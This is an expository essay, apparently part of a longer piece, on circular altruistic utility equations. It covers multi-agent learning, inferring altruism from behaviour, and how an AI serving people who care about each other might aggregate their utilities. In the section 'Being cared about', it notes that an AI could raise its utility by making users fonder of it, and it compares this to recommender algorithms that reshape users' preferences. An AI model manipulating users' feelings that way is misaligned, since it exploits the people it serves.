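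A fixed level does have the advantage that the reward is always finite. For 24 of the 49 pairs of weights in the experiments, the product of the two weights is at least one in absolute value, so the reward would not converge if the nesting continued forever. The designers could use these pairs anyway, but each robot's priorities then depend heavily on where the nesting stops. If both weights are 2, the reward is v₁ + 2v₂ at level 1 and 5v₁ + 2v₂ at level 2. The weight on v₂ is twice the weight on v₁ at every odd level and less than half of it at every even level, so each robot puts its partner first at odd levels and itself first at even ones.

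If a robot puts a weight of 2 on its partner's reward and the partner puts a weight of −2 on the robot's, the robot's reward at level 2 is −3v₁ + 2v₂. The robot would try to fail at its own task, because failing would please its partner and the robot cares more about that than about the task. But the equations have a sensible solution for this pair, in which the robot's reward is 0.2v₁ + 0.4v₂ and it wants both of them to succeed.

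### How many rounds are enough

With weaker feelings, stopping early causes a limited error. Let s be the largest sum of absolute weights that any agent gives to the others, and suppose that s is below one. The first round of caring changes nobody's total by more than s times the largest private payoff, the second by no more than s² times, and so on. Stopping after k rounds leaves out all the later ones, which add up to at most

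sᵏ⁺¹/(1 − s)

times the largest private payoff. The largest total that anyone could possibly have is 1/(1 − s) times that payoff. As a share of this largest total, the error is therefore at most sᵏ⁺¹.

| Largest sum of weights (s) | Largest error at level 2 | Rounds that guarantee an error of at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 6 |
| 0.8 | 51.2% | 20 |
| 0.9 | 72.9% | 43 |
| 0.99 | 97.0% | 458 |

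The error equals the bound when everyone has the same private payoff and everyone's weights are positive and add up to the same total.

Two robots can get their totals badly wrong and still make the right choices, as the level 1 robot does. With three robots, the choices go wrong too. If each puts a weight of 0.4 on each of the others, the weight it gives a partner's payoff relative to its own is 0.4 at level 1, 0.42 at level 2, 0.52 at level 3 and 0.6 at level 6, and approaches 0.67 at higher levels. A robot that ignores the weight its partners put on each other is therefore more selfish than its own weights imply. Tejwani and colleagues tested only pairs, so this problem didn't arise.

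Extra levels take a lot of computation in a group, because every robot has to model every other robot's model of the rest. With five robots, there are 16 chains of estimates at level 2 and 4,096 at level 6. A robot that already had good estimates of everyone's weights and payoffs could skip the chains and solve U = v + AU directly, provided the regress converges. This would give it the right values, but it would still need some levels of modeling to predict what the others will do.

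### Sharing only what the world pays out

Many designers of learning agents avoid the regress by including the other agents' private payoffs in each agent's goal. In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, several agents learn by trial and error from rewards that their environment gives them. If each agent's goal contains only these original rewards, its own and the others', the goals are not circular.

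*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) gives each agent an inclusive reward, made up of its own reward plus every other agent's reward weighted by the similarity of their simulated genes. If two agents share three quarters of their genes, the first pursues v₁ + ¾v₂ and the second pursues v₂ + ¾v₁. In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by c and raises the other's by b, such an agent does better by cooperating if ¾b is more than c. Two agents with identical genes would both maximise their combined reward. If each instead added the other's *inclusive* reward to its own reward, both weights would be 1, and they would face the same problem as Pearce's lovers, each of whom had to be happier than the other.

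Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, add a concern for equality. For two agents with positive returns, the first one's utility is

u₁ = (αv₁ᵖ + (1 − α)v₂ᵖ)¹ᐟᵖ

where v₁ and v₂ are the rewards that each agent collects over time, α is the first agent's selfishness, and p determines how much it minds inequality. When p is 1, this is an ordinary weighted average. Lower values of p penalise unequal outcomes. With the paper's setting of α = 0.3 and p = 0.2, returns of 10 each are worth 10 to the agent. If it gets nothing and its partner gets 20, that is worth only 3.4, compared with 14 under the weighted average.

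Wei and colleagues tried this in Cleanup, a game in which agents earn rewards by picking apples, and the apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river. They used a hard version for two players, where cleaning fails half the time. With the new utility, both agents learned to clean in nine of ten runs, and the pair collected 0.31 rewards per step. With selfish agents, the pair collected 0.12 rewards per step, and in no run did both learn to clean.

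Agents that both received the group's average reward had no conflict of interest, yet they never shared the cleaning either, and collected only 0.18. One of them always ended up cleaning while the other picked apples. So the effect of a social preference on learning agents depends on what it leads them to try, as well as on which outcomes it ranks highest. Rewards and work also became much less equal when agents were so altruistic that they put very little weight on their own returns.

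### Judging others by oneself

These agents still have to know each other's rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) drops this requirement. Each agent sees what the others observe and do, but receives only its own reward. It learns to predict that reward from its own experience, then applies the same prediction to what happens to the others to estimate what it would have earned in their place.

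Estimating other agents' rewards works well when all agents have the same reward function. In Cleanup and in Escape Room, a game where some agents must lose reward by pulling a lever so that others can leave, the best agents that estimated rewards did as well as agents that saw the true ones. In Cleanup, agents that disliked inequality produced more when they estimated rewards than when they saw them, and the worst-off agent got more than twice as much. In a third game, where agents must avoid overharvesting apples, seeing the true rewards led to higher production, but almost all of the extra went to one agent.

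When the two agents' reward functions differ, the estimate no longer measures the other agent's payoff. The first agent's concern is then paternalistic, and predicting its own reward more accurately would not correct this.

One version of the method comes close to a nested reward. An agent that has just cleaned the river looks badly off, although it will soon have apples to pick. To allow for this, each agent adds an estimate of how well the other will do in the future, based on how well it would expect to do itself in the other's position. That estimate includes the agent's own concern for others, so it treats the other agent as having the same concern. The regress therefore arises because the agent imagines a copy of itself in the other's place.

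This loop can run away like any other. Suppose everyone receives a constant reward r in a game that never ends. Each agent adds α times the others' average standing to its own reward. An agent's standing consists of a running total of its past rewards, which keeps a fraction d of its value at each step, and the estimate of its future, discounted by a factor γ per step. With the scaling that Mohamed and colleagues use, each agent's goal u then satisfies

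u = r + α(r + γu)/(1 − d)

The weight on u on the right-hand side, αγ/(1 − d), must be below one. If d is 0.9 and γ is 0.99, α must be below about 0.1. In games that end, u stays finite but can become large. Mohamed and colleagues found that the look-ahead works best for agents that dislike inequality. Such agents respond only to differences, so an equally good future for everyone cancels out.

### Working out altruism from behaviour

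Another approach is to observe agents and infer how altruistic they are. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that in a group of n, agent i pursues

vᵢ + λᵢ/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' private payoffs)

The altruism level λᵢ is positive for a kind agent, zero for a selfish one and negative for a spiteful one. The observer knows neither λᵢ nor the private payoffs.

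Rewards are hard to infer from behaviour because one pattern of behaviour can have several explanations. A chef who keeps blocking the stove may want it left unused, or may want to annoy a colleague who likes cooking. Watching the chef work with someone else helps to tell which. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if each agent appears in two groups, and the groups create sufficiently different situations, an observer can recover every altruism level exactly and every private payoff up to a constant. With a single group, the payoffs remain ambiguous even if the observer already knows how altruistic everyone is.

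In simulated three-player games, the best method had an error of 0.024 in estimating altruism, on a scale where random guessing has an error of 1. When restricted to one group, the same method had an error of 0.352. Two existing methods, adapted to the problem but not to several groups, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313.

They then simulated a kitchen with three mildly spiteful chefs, two of whom work each shift, and replaced one chef with an AI that pursues its own estimated payoff plus a chosen multiple of its partner's. When the AI had learned from all three pairings, raising that multiple helped its partner almost as much as if the AI had known the true payoffs. For an AI that used one of the existing methods and had seen only one pairing, raising the multiple did not help its partner more and sometimes did harm, because the AI was acting on a poor estimate of its partner's payoff.

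For pairs like the chefs, leaving out the regress makes little difference, since caring about total utility leads to the same ratio. In larger groups, it could mislead the observer. If people divided a total direct weight of 0.8 equally among the others, the observer would infer an altruism level of 0.8 in pairs but 1.33 in groups of three. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that an agent's altruism doesn't depend on who it is with, so a change like this would count against their model. If people count only the feelings of those present, the change would also be a sign of nested caring.

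Nested caring could be detectable even in a couple if their choices are noisy. Villin and Dimitrakakis model agents that sometimes make mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake. Suppose two dinners differ by 1 on Romeo's scale without the regress. With weights of 0.8 and 0.5, the regress increases this difference to 1.67. Under a standard rule for noisy choice, he would pick the better dinner 84% of the time instead of 73%. A more careful Romeo would pick it just as often without the regress, so an observer would need to know how careful he is, for example from his choices with a partner who doesn't care about him.

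An observer may also not know how deeply an agent reasons. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) suggests estimating this depth together with social preferences, because two people with the same preferences can choose differently if one thinks further ahead about what others will do. In a Social MDP, depth also changes how much an agent values its partner's reward relative to its own. A robot that would give up to 0.4 units of its own reward for each unit its partner gains could be a level 1 robot with a weight of 0.4, or a level 2 robot in a pair whose weights are both 0.5.

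*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates such weights for three language models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Its formula divides the weight on money between the model's own payoff and its partner's, and adds terms for inequality and the environment. The estimates also allow for mistakes, short-sightedness and a tendency to repeat earlier choices.

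When the models chose between ways of dividing money, they put about equal weight on both payoffs. In three games about contributing to a common good, avoiding a shared loss and managing a shared resource, the weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. With instructions, the models behaved in the games as if the partner's share of the weight averaged 0.05 when they were told to care only about themselves and 0.93 when they were told to care only about their partner.

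A weight measured in one setting may therefore be a poor guide to another, even without a regress. No regress could arise here, because each model's partner was a script that followed a fixed rule, which the model knew in advance. The script earned a payoff but had no concern for the model that the model could have cared about in turn.

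## An AI serving people who care about each other

Unlike the scripts in that experiment, people care about others, so an AI that serves several people needs some way to handle their concern for one another, and perhaps for the AI.

### Being cared about

Let the AI be agent 0, with no private payoff. It puts a weight wₕ on the total utility of each user h, and each user puts a weight cₕ on the AI's total utility. For now, the users are strangers to each other:

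U₀ = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …

Uₕ = vₕ + cₕU₀

Putting the users' equations into the AI's gives U₀ = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) + kU₀, where k = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … . So

U₀ = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …)/(1 − k)

As with the volunteers who cared about their group's success, the regress converges if k is below one. (The AI is selfless, but its users have stakes, so it avoids the fate of Rawls's voters.)

The weights cₕ appear only in k. Being cared about therefore changes the scale of the AI's utility but not its ranking of outcomes, which depends only on w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … .

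It does change how the users rank outcomes. Suppose Ann and Ben have never met but use the same AI, which puts a weight of 0.5 on each of them, and each puts 0.4 on the AI. Then k is 0.4, and Ann's total utility is

U₁ = (4/3)v₁ + (1/3)v₂

Ann values the payoff of Ben, a stranger, at one quarter of her own, because she cares about the AI and what is good for Ben is good for the AI. The direct route from Ann through the AI to Ben has a weight of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The rest comes from Ben's concern for the AI. If he lost it, Ann would value his payoff at 0.2 of her own.

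People who cared about an agent with aims of its own would also be drawn toward those aims. In Simon and colleagues' volunteer example, eight members decide what share of their waking hours to spend promoting their group's next activity. If they considered only their private payoffs, they would spend none. But they care about the group, which gains directly from the promotion, so each prefers to spend about an hour a week on it. If the AI also had a private payoff, Ann would value that payoff half as much as her own.

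All this assumes that the weights cₕ are fixed. If Ann and Ben each have a private payoff of 1, the AI's total utility is 1.67. If the AI could make them fonder of it, raising both weights from 0.4 to 0.8, its total would rise to 5 even though neither private payoff had improved. To reach 5 by serving them better, it would have to triple both payoffs. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) describes a similar problem with the algorithms that select social media content. They maximise clicks, and one way to do that is to change users' preferences so that their clicks are easier to predict. An AI that maximised w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ directly would rank outcomes the same way when users' feelings are fixed, but would gain nothing by making users fonder of it.

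### Adding users up or averaging them

If the AI puts a weight of 0.5 on each of two users, its total utility is the average of theirs. If it added their totals instead, it would put a weight of 1 on each, and k would be the sum of the users' weights on the AI. With each user's weight at 0.4, k would be 0.8 for two users and 1.2 for three, so adding the third user would make the regress diverge. With a million users who put equal weights on the AI, each weight would have to be below one millionth to keep k below 1. If the AI averages, k is the average of the users' weights, which is 0.4 for any number of users with that weight.

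For a fixed set of users, adding and averaging their utilities rank outcomes identically. The two methods differ in how much one person's gain moves the AI's result. Suppose one of a million users gains one unit. If the AI adds, the total also rises by one unit, and the users then gain 0.4 each, or 400,000 units in all. If it averages, the average rises by a millionth of a unit, and the users then gain 0.4 units in all. A small weight on the sum can describe the same feeling as a large weight on the average, so the effect depends on how strongly people respond in practice, whichever scale the designer uses.

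Averaging also limits users' concern for strangers. With ten users who each put a weight of 0.4 on the AI, Ann values each stranger's payoff at one sixteenth of her own and all nine strangers' payoffs together at 0.56 of her own. This total approaches two thirds as the number of users grows.

Adding users' utilities and averaging them can lead to different choices when the AI influences who its users are. An AI that adds would take on anyone with a positive total utility, while one that averages could raise the average by losing a user who is less happy than the rest. Russell traces the debate over comparing populations of different sizes to Henry Sidgwick in 1874, and suspects that philosophers are still missing some of the axioms needed to settle it.

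### Two friends and a loner

Now suppose that Ann and Ben are friends, each with a weight of 0.5 on the other, and that a third user, Cleo, is a loner who cares about nobody and whom nobody cares about. The AI puts equal weights on their total utilities. Leaving out any feelings toward the AI, the sum that it maximises is

U₁ + U₂ + U₃ = 2v₁ + 2v₂ + v₃

When the AI adds up everyone's totals, each friend's private payoff counts twice as much as Cleo's. One more unit for Ann raises her own total by 4/3 and Ben's by 2/3, as at their first dinner, so the AI's sum rises by 2. One more unit for Cleo raises only her own total, so the sum rises by 1.

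The extra weight goes to people who are loved, whether or not they love anyone. If Ben stopped caring about Ann while she still cared about him, his payoff would count 1.5 times and hers once.

Suppose the AI has nine forkfuls of spaghetti to share among Ann, Ben and Cleo, and each private payoff is again the square root of the forkfuls eaten. If the AI maximised the sum of private payoffs, it would give each person three. If it instead maximised the sum of total utilities, it would give Ann and Ben four each and Cleo one.

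If the users care about the AI too, these shares stay the same, but the feedback strengthens because each friend also enjoys the other's pleasure in the AI's success. If the users each put a weight of 0.4 on an AI that averages, k rises from 0.4 to 0.67. The users could then put a weight of at most 0.6 on the AI, instead of 1.

The AI need not weight its users equally. Russell imagines a household robot, Robbie, whose owner, Harriet, comes home starving. Robbie tells her it is leaving to help people in Somalia who need it more. Nobody would buy such a robot, so Russell thinks it would need some loyalty to its owner. But loyalty is a weight that someone chooses for a reason, and nobody chose to give Cleo half the weight of the others.

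Russell's own model of altruistic users avoids the regress. Alice's utility is her intrinsic well-being plus a "caring factor" times Bob's intrinsic well-being, and Bob's utility has the same form. Intrinsic well-being is a private payoff, covering things like shelter, warmth and safety. In an endnote, Russell mentions an alternative where Alice cares about Bob's overall utility. He says that its circular equations sometimes have stable solutions, but that one can question the underlying model.

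Robbie then maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. For two people, Russell's model leads to the same choices as the circular equations, but with a third person the choices can differ. The payoffs of the two friends, Ann and Ben, each count 1.5 times as much as Cleo's in Russell's model, compared with twice as much in the circular equations.

Russell accepts that such a robot can favour the less caring of two people. Suppose Alice is selfish, Bob has a caring factor of 0.5 toward her, and the robot, Robbie, has 13 forkfuls to divide. Robbie maximises 1.5 times Alice's intrinsic well-being plus Bob's, so Alice gets nine forkfuls and Bob gets four. Bob's intrinsic well-being is then 2 and Alice's is 3, but his overall utility is 3.5, which is higher than hers. Russell writes that readers may find this grossly unfair, but in this model Bob is content with it. He would even resist a transfer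 from Alice to himself because it would make him less happy.

That last claim doesn't follow from the model. When the sum is at its maximum, a very small transfer leaves it unchanged, so Bob gains whatever a selfish Alice loses. If one forkful moved from Alice to Bob, his overall utility would rise from 3.5 to 3.65. He could resist a transfer only if Robbie had already given Alice everything. Bob may still accept the division out of fairness or good nature, but his caring factor alone doesn't make him want it.

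### Whether this is double counting

Double counting didn't affect which dinners Ann preferred, but it does affect what an AI chooses when it adds up several people's total utilities.

Bell and Keeney (2009), in *Altruistic Utility Functions for Joint Decisions*, separate people's personal preferences from their altruistic ones. An AI that followed their rule and cared only about private payoffs would maximise the weighted sum w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where Cleo would count as much as each of the friends if the weights were equal.

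Their story of a couple called Joan and Dan gives a practical reason for keeping the two kinds of preference apart. Each wants to choose a restaurant the other will like, and each guesses that the other would prefer the French one. Joan suggests it, Dan agrees because he thinks she wants it, and over dinner they discover that both would have preferred the Thai restaurant. An AI that asked each of them where to go could make the same mistake, because both would name the restaurant they thought the other preferred, and the AI wouldn't learn what either wanted to eat.

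Simon and colleagues reply that a person's private payoff is only a proxy for their well-being. If Ben's happiness is part of Ann's, an AI that looks only at her private payoff misjudges how she is doing. This is a good argument about how to describe Ann, but it doesn't settle what the AI should add up, a question they explicitly avoid.

Adding up altruistic feelings is sometimes a mistake, because it can count people's concern for each other's benefits but leave out their concern for each other's costs. Simon and colleagues cite Bergstrom's example of a couple choosing between two apartments. Suppose the larger one is worth 400 a month more to each of them but costs 1,000 more, which they split. If each also values the other's enjoyment half as much as their own, the larger apartment seems to be worth an extra 600 to each and 1,200 in total, which is more than the extra rent. But someone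 who cares about a partner's enjoyment should also care about the partner's rent. Each of them loses 100 directly and another 50 in sympathy, so they should stay in the smaller apartment.

The friends and the loner involve no such error, because the equations include every gain and loss. The economist Ng (1999) argues in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* that the answer depends on what kind of concern Ann has. If she feels better when Ben does well, Ng calls this "minding", and it is part of her happiness. If she would merely choose to help him, even if doing so made her less happy overall, he calls it "concerning". To show that pure concern exists, he imagines a devil who offers you two buttons. One gives you slightly more happiness and sends everyone else to hell. The other gives everyone a good life. You will remember nothing whichever you press. Most people would press the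 second, although they would never feel satisfaction at having done so.

Ng would count minding and leave out concern, because a planner who adds up everyone's happiness has already shown full concern for each person. In his example, a society chooses between outcome A, which gives the first person a welfare of 2 and the second 7, and outcome B, which gives them 6 and 2. Total welfare is higher in A, by 9 to 8. If the second person's utility includes half of the first person's welfare, total utility is higher in B, by 11 to 10. Yet the second person prefers A, by 8 to 5. A planner who chose B would be using her concern for the first person to overrule her own judgment, which already takes that concern into account.

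On Ng's view, the friends' double weight is legitimate if Ann and Ben are like Romeo and Juliet, whose gauges measured feelings. If their weights describe only what they would give up for each other, the AI should ignore those weights. He supports the first claim with a case in which two people draw lots to decide who must die. One has no close friends, and the other has many relatives who would grieve. Ng expects most people to hope the second survives, since her death would cause more suffering. That seems right, but people can hope she survives a fair lottery without wanting an AI to skip the lottery and save her.

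Ronald Dworkin objected to counting such preferences at all, as Chang (2000) explains in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, a law article on which preferences a just society should count. Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, for one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences about what other people get. He called counting external preferences "a form of double counting", because a person's chances would then depend on how much others liked them, as Cleo's do. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered that leaving external preferences out is a form of "undercounting", which denies equal respect to the people who hold them. Chang thinks Dworkin's phrase begs the question, since counting a preference looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that it shouldn't count.

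The equations support both descriptions. Rearranging the friends' equations gives v₁ = U₁ − ½U₂ and v₂ = U₂ − ½U₁, so

v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = ½U₁ + ½U₂ + U₃

An AI that weights everyone's private payoff equally gives each friend's total utility half the weight of Cleo's. If it instead weights everyone's total utility equally, each friend's private payoff counts twice as much as hers. Someone has to choose which of the two to weight equally, because the arithmetic doesn't settle it.

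The sum of private payoffs gives each person's total utility a weight of one minus all the care that person receives. When someone receives more than one unit of care, this weight is negative, and an AI that maximizes the sum can reject an outcome that everyone prefers. Suppose two parents each put a weight of 0.8 on their baby daughter, who cares about nobody yet, and each parent would have to give up 0.7 for her to gain 1. Each parent's total utility would rise by 0.1 and hers by 1, but the sum of private payoffs would fall by 0.4, so the AI would advise against the sacrifice.

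Chang worries about the same tendency in Dworkin's view. Someone who followed it strictly would have a reason to discourage environmentalists from recycling, because their satisfaction comes from their moral beliefs. Chang would let people act on such beliefs in their own lives and exclude only preferences about how others should fare. Under his theory, we should choose an outcome that everyone prefers, and fairness matters only when preferences conflict. An AI that worked this way would let the parents make their sacrifice, but it would still refuse to take spaghetti from Cleo on the grounds that Ann and Ben have each other.

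### A user who wishes another ill

Suppose that Ann also comes to dislike Cleo, and puts a weight of −0.5 on Cleo's total utility. Each unit Cleo gains now directly lowers Ann's utility by 0.5. Ann's unhappiness makes Ben unhappy, which makes Ann unhappier still, and together the two friends lose one unit, which cancels Cleo's gain. An AI that adds up total utilities would therefore give Cleo no weight and no spaghetti. If Ann's dislike grew to −0.6, the AI would throw food away rather than let Cleo eat it.

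| What the AI adds up | Weight on each friend's payoff | Weight on Cleo's | Weight on Cleo's if Ann wishes her ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private payoffs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Utilities in Russell's model, without the regress | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total utilities | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total utilities, with ill will removed | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Only the private-payoff rule treats all three people alike in both cases. Ben does not dislike Cleo, but his affection for Ann doubles the effect of Ann's dislike of Cleo.

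Even weak ill will can have this effect if enough people share it. Chang discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of an intolerant majority that finds the very presence of a minority disagreeable. R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism by saying that nobody hates intensely enough for their hatred to outweigh the victims' suffering. Chang answers that one can always increase the number of people who hate. If a hundred unconnected users each put a weight of −0.01 on Cleo, they cancel her payoff, and one more makes the AI prefer her to be worse off.

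The political theorist Robert Goodin proposed "laundering" preferences, which means excluding certain kinds before adding up the rest. The last row of the table does this by setting Ann's negative weight to zero before solving the equations. John Harsanyi, whose theorem Russell uses to justify maximising a weighted sum of utilities, at first excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice but kept altruism. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill toward everyone, and that goodwill toward one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt another.

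This argument is about which feelings deserve support, not about double counting. Ann's pleasure at Cleo's misfortune enters the sum in the same way as her pleasure at Ben's good fortune, so if one is double counting, the other is too. Ng's distinction doesn't separate them either. If Ann really feels better when Cleo suffers, that feeling is part of her happiness, and Ng's only reasons to disregard it would be practical difficulties or harmful side effects.

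Removing ill will alone also leaves the effects of favouritism in place. Chang gives the example of a white man who enjoys the success of black people but enjoys that of other white people more. Suppose nine users each put a weight of 0.1 on each of the other eight, and none of them has any feelings about a tenth user. Each of the nine then counts five times as much as the tenth. Harsanyi came to agree with Dworkin that all external preferences should be excluded, including altruistic ones.

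Russell stays closer to Harsanyi's earlier position. He keeps positive caring factors and suggests that designers cautiously bias the AI against negative ones. Slides from one of his talks, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), include the instruction to "zero out" sadism, pride and envy. He is more hesitant in the book. Envy and pride are much more common than sadism, and he warns that they may be essential to self-esteem, especially in positive forms such as self-respect and admiration for others.

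They are also hard to separate from a lack of care. In Russell's formula, if Alice has a caring factor C toward Bob, an envy coefficient E and a pride coefficient P, both applied to the difference between their payoffs, her utility is

(1 + E + P)v₁ + (C − E − P)v₂

where v₁ is her own payoff and v₂ is Bob's. Suppose C is 0.8, E is 0.2 and P is zero. Alice then weighs Bob's payoff at 0.6 and her own at 1.2, and divides things with him exactly as she would if she cared about him with a factor of 0.5 and felt no envy. A robot that removed envy would need to know which Alice it was serving, since it should credit her with a caring factor of 0.8 in one case and 0.5 in the other. The method of Villin and Dimitrakakis wouldn't help, because it gives each person a single altruism level, in which care and envy have already cancelled. An AI that counted only private payoffs would not have to tell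 the two Alices apart, but it would still need to know how much each person gets from the dinner itself.
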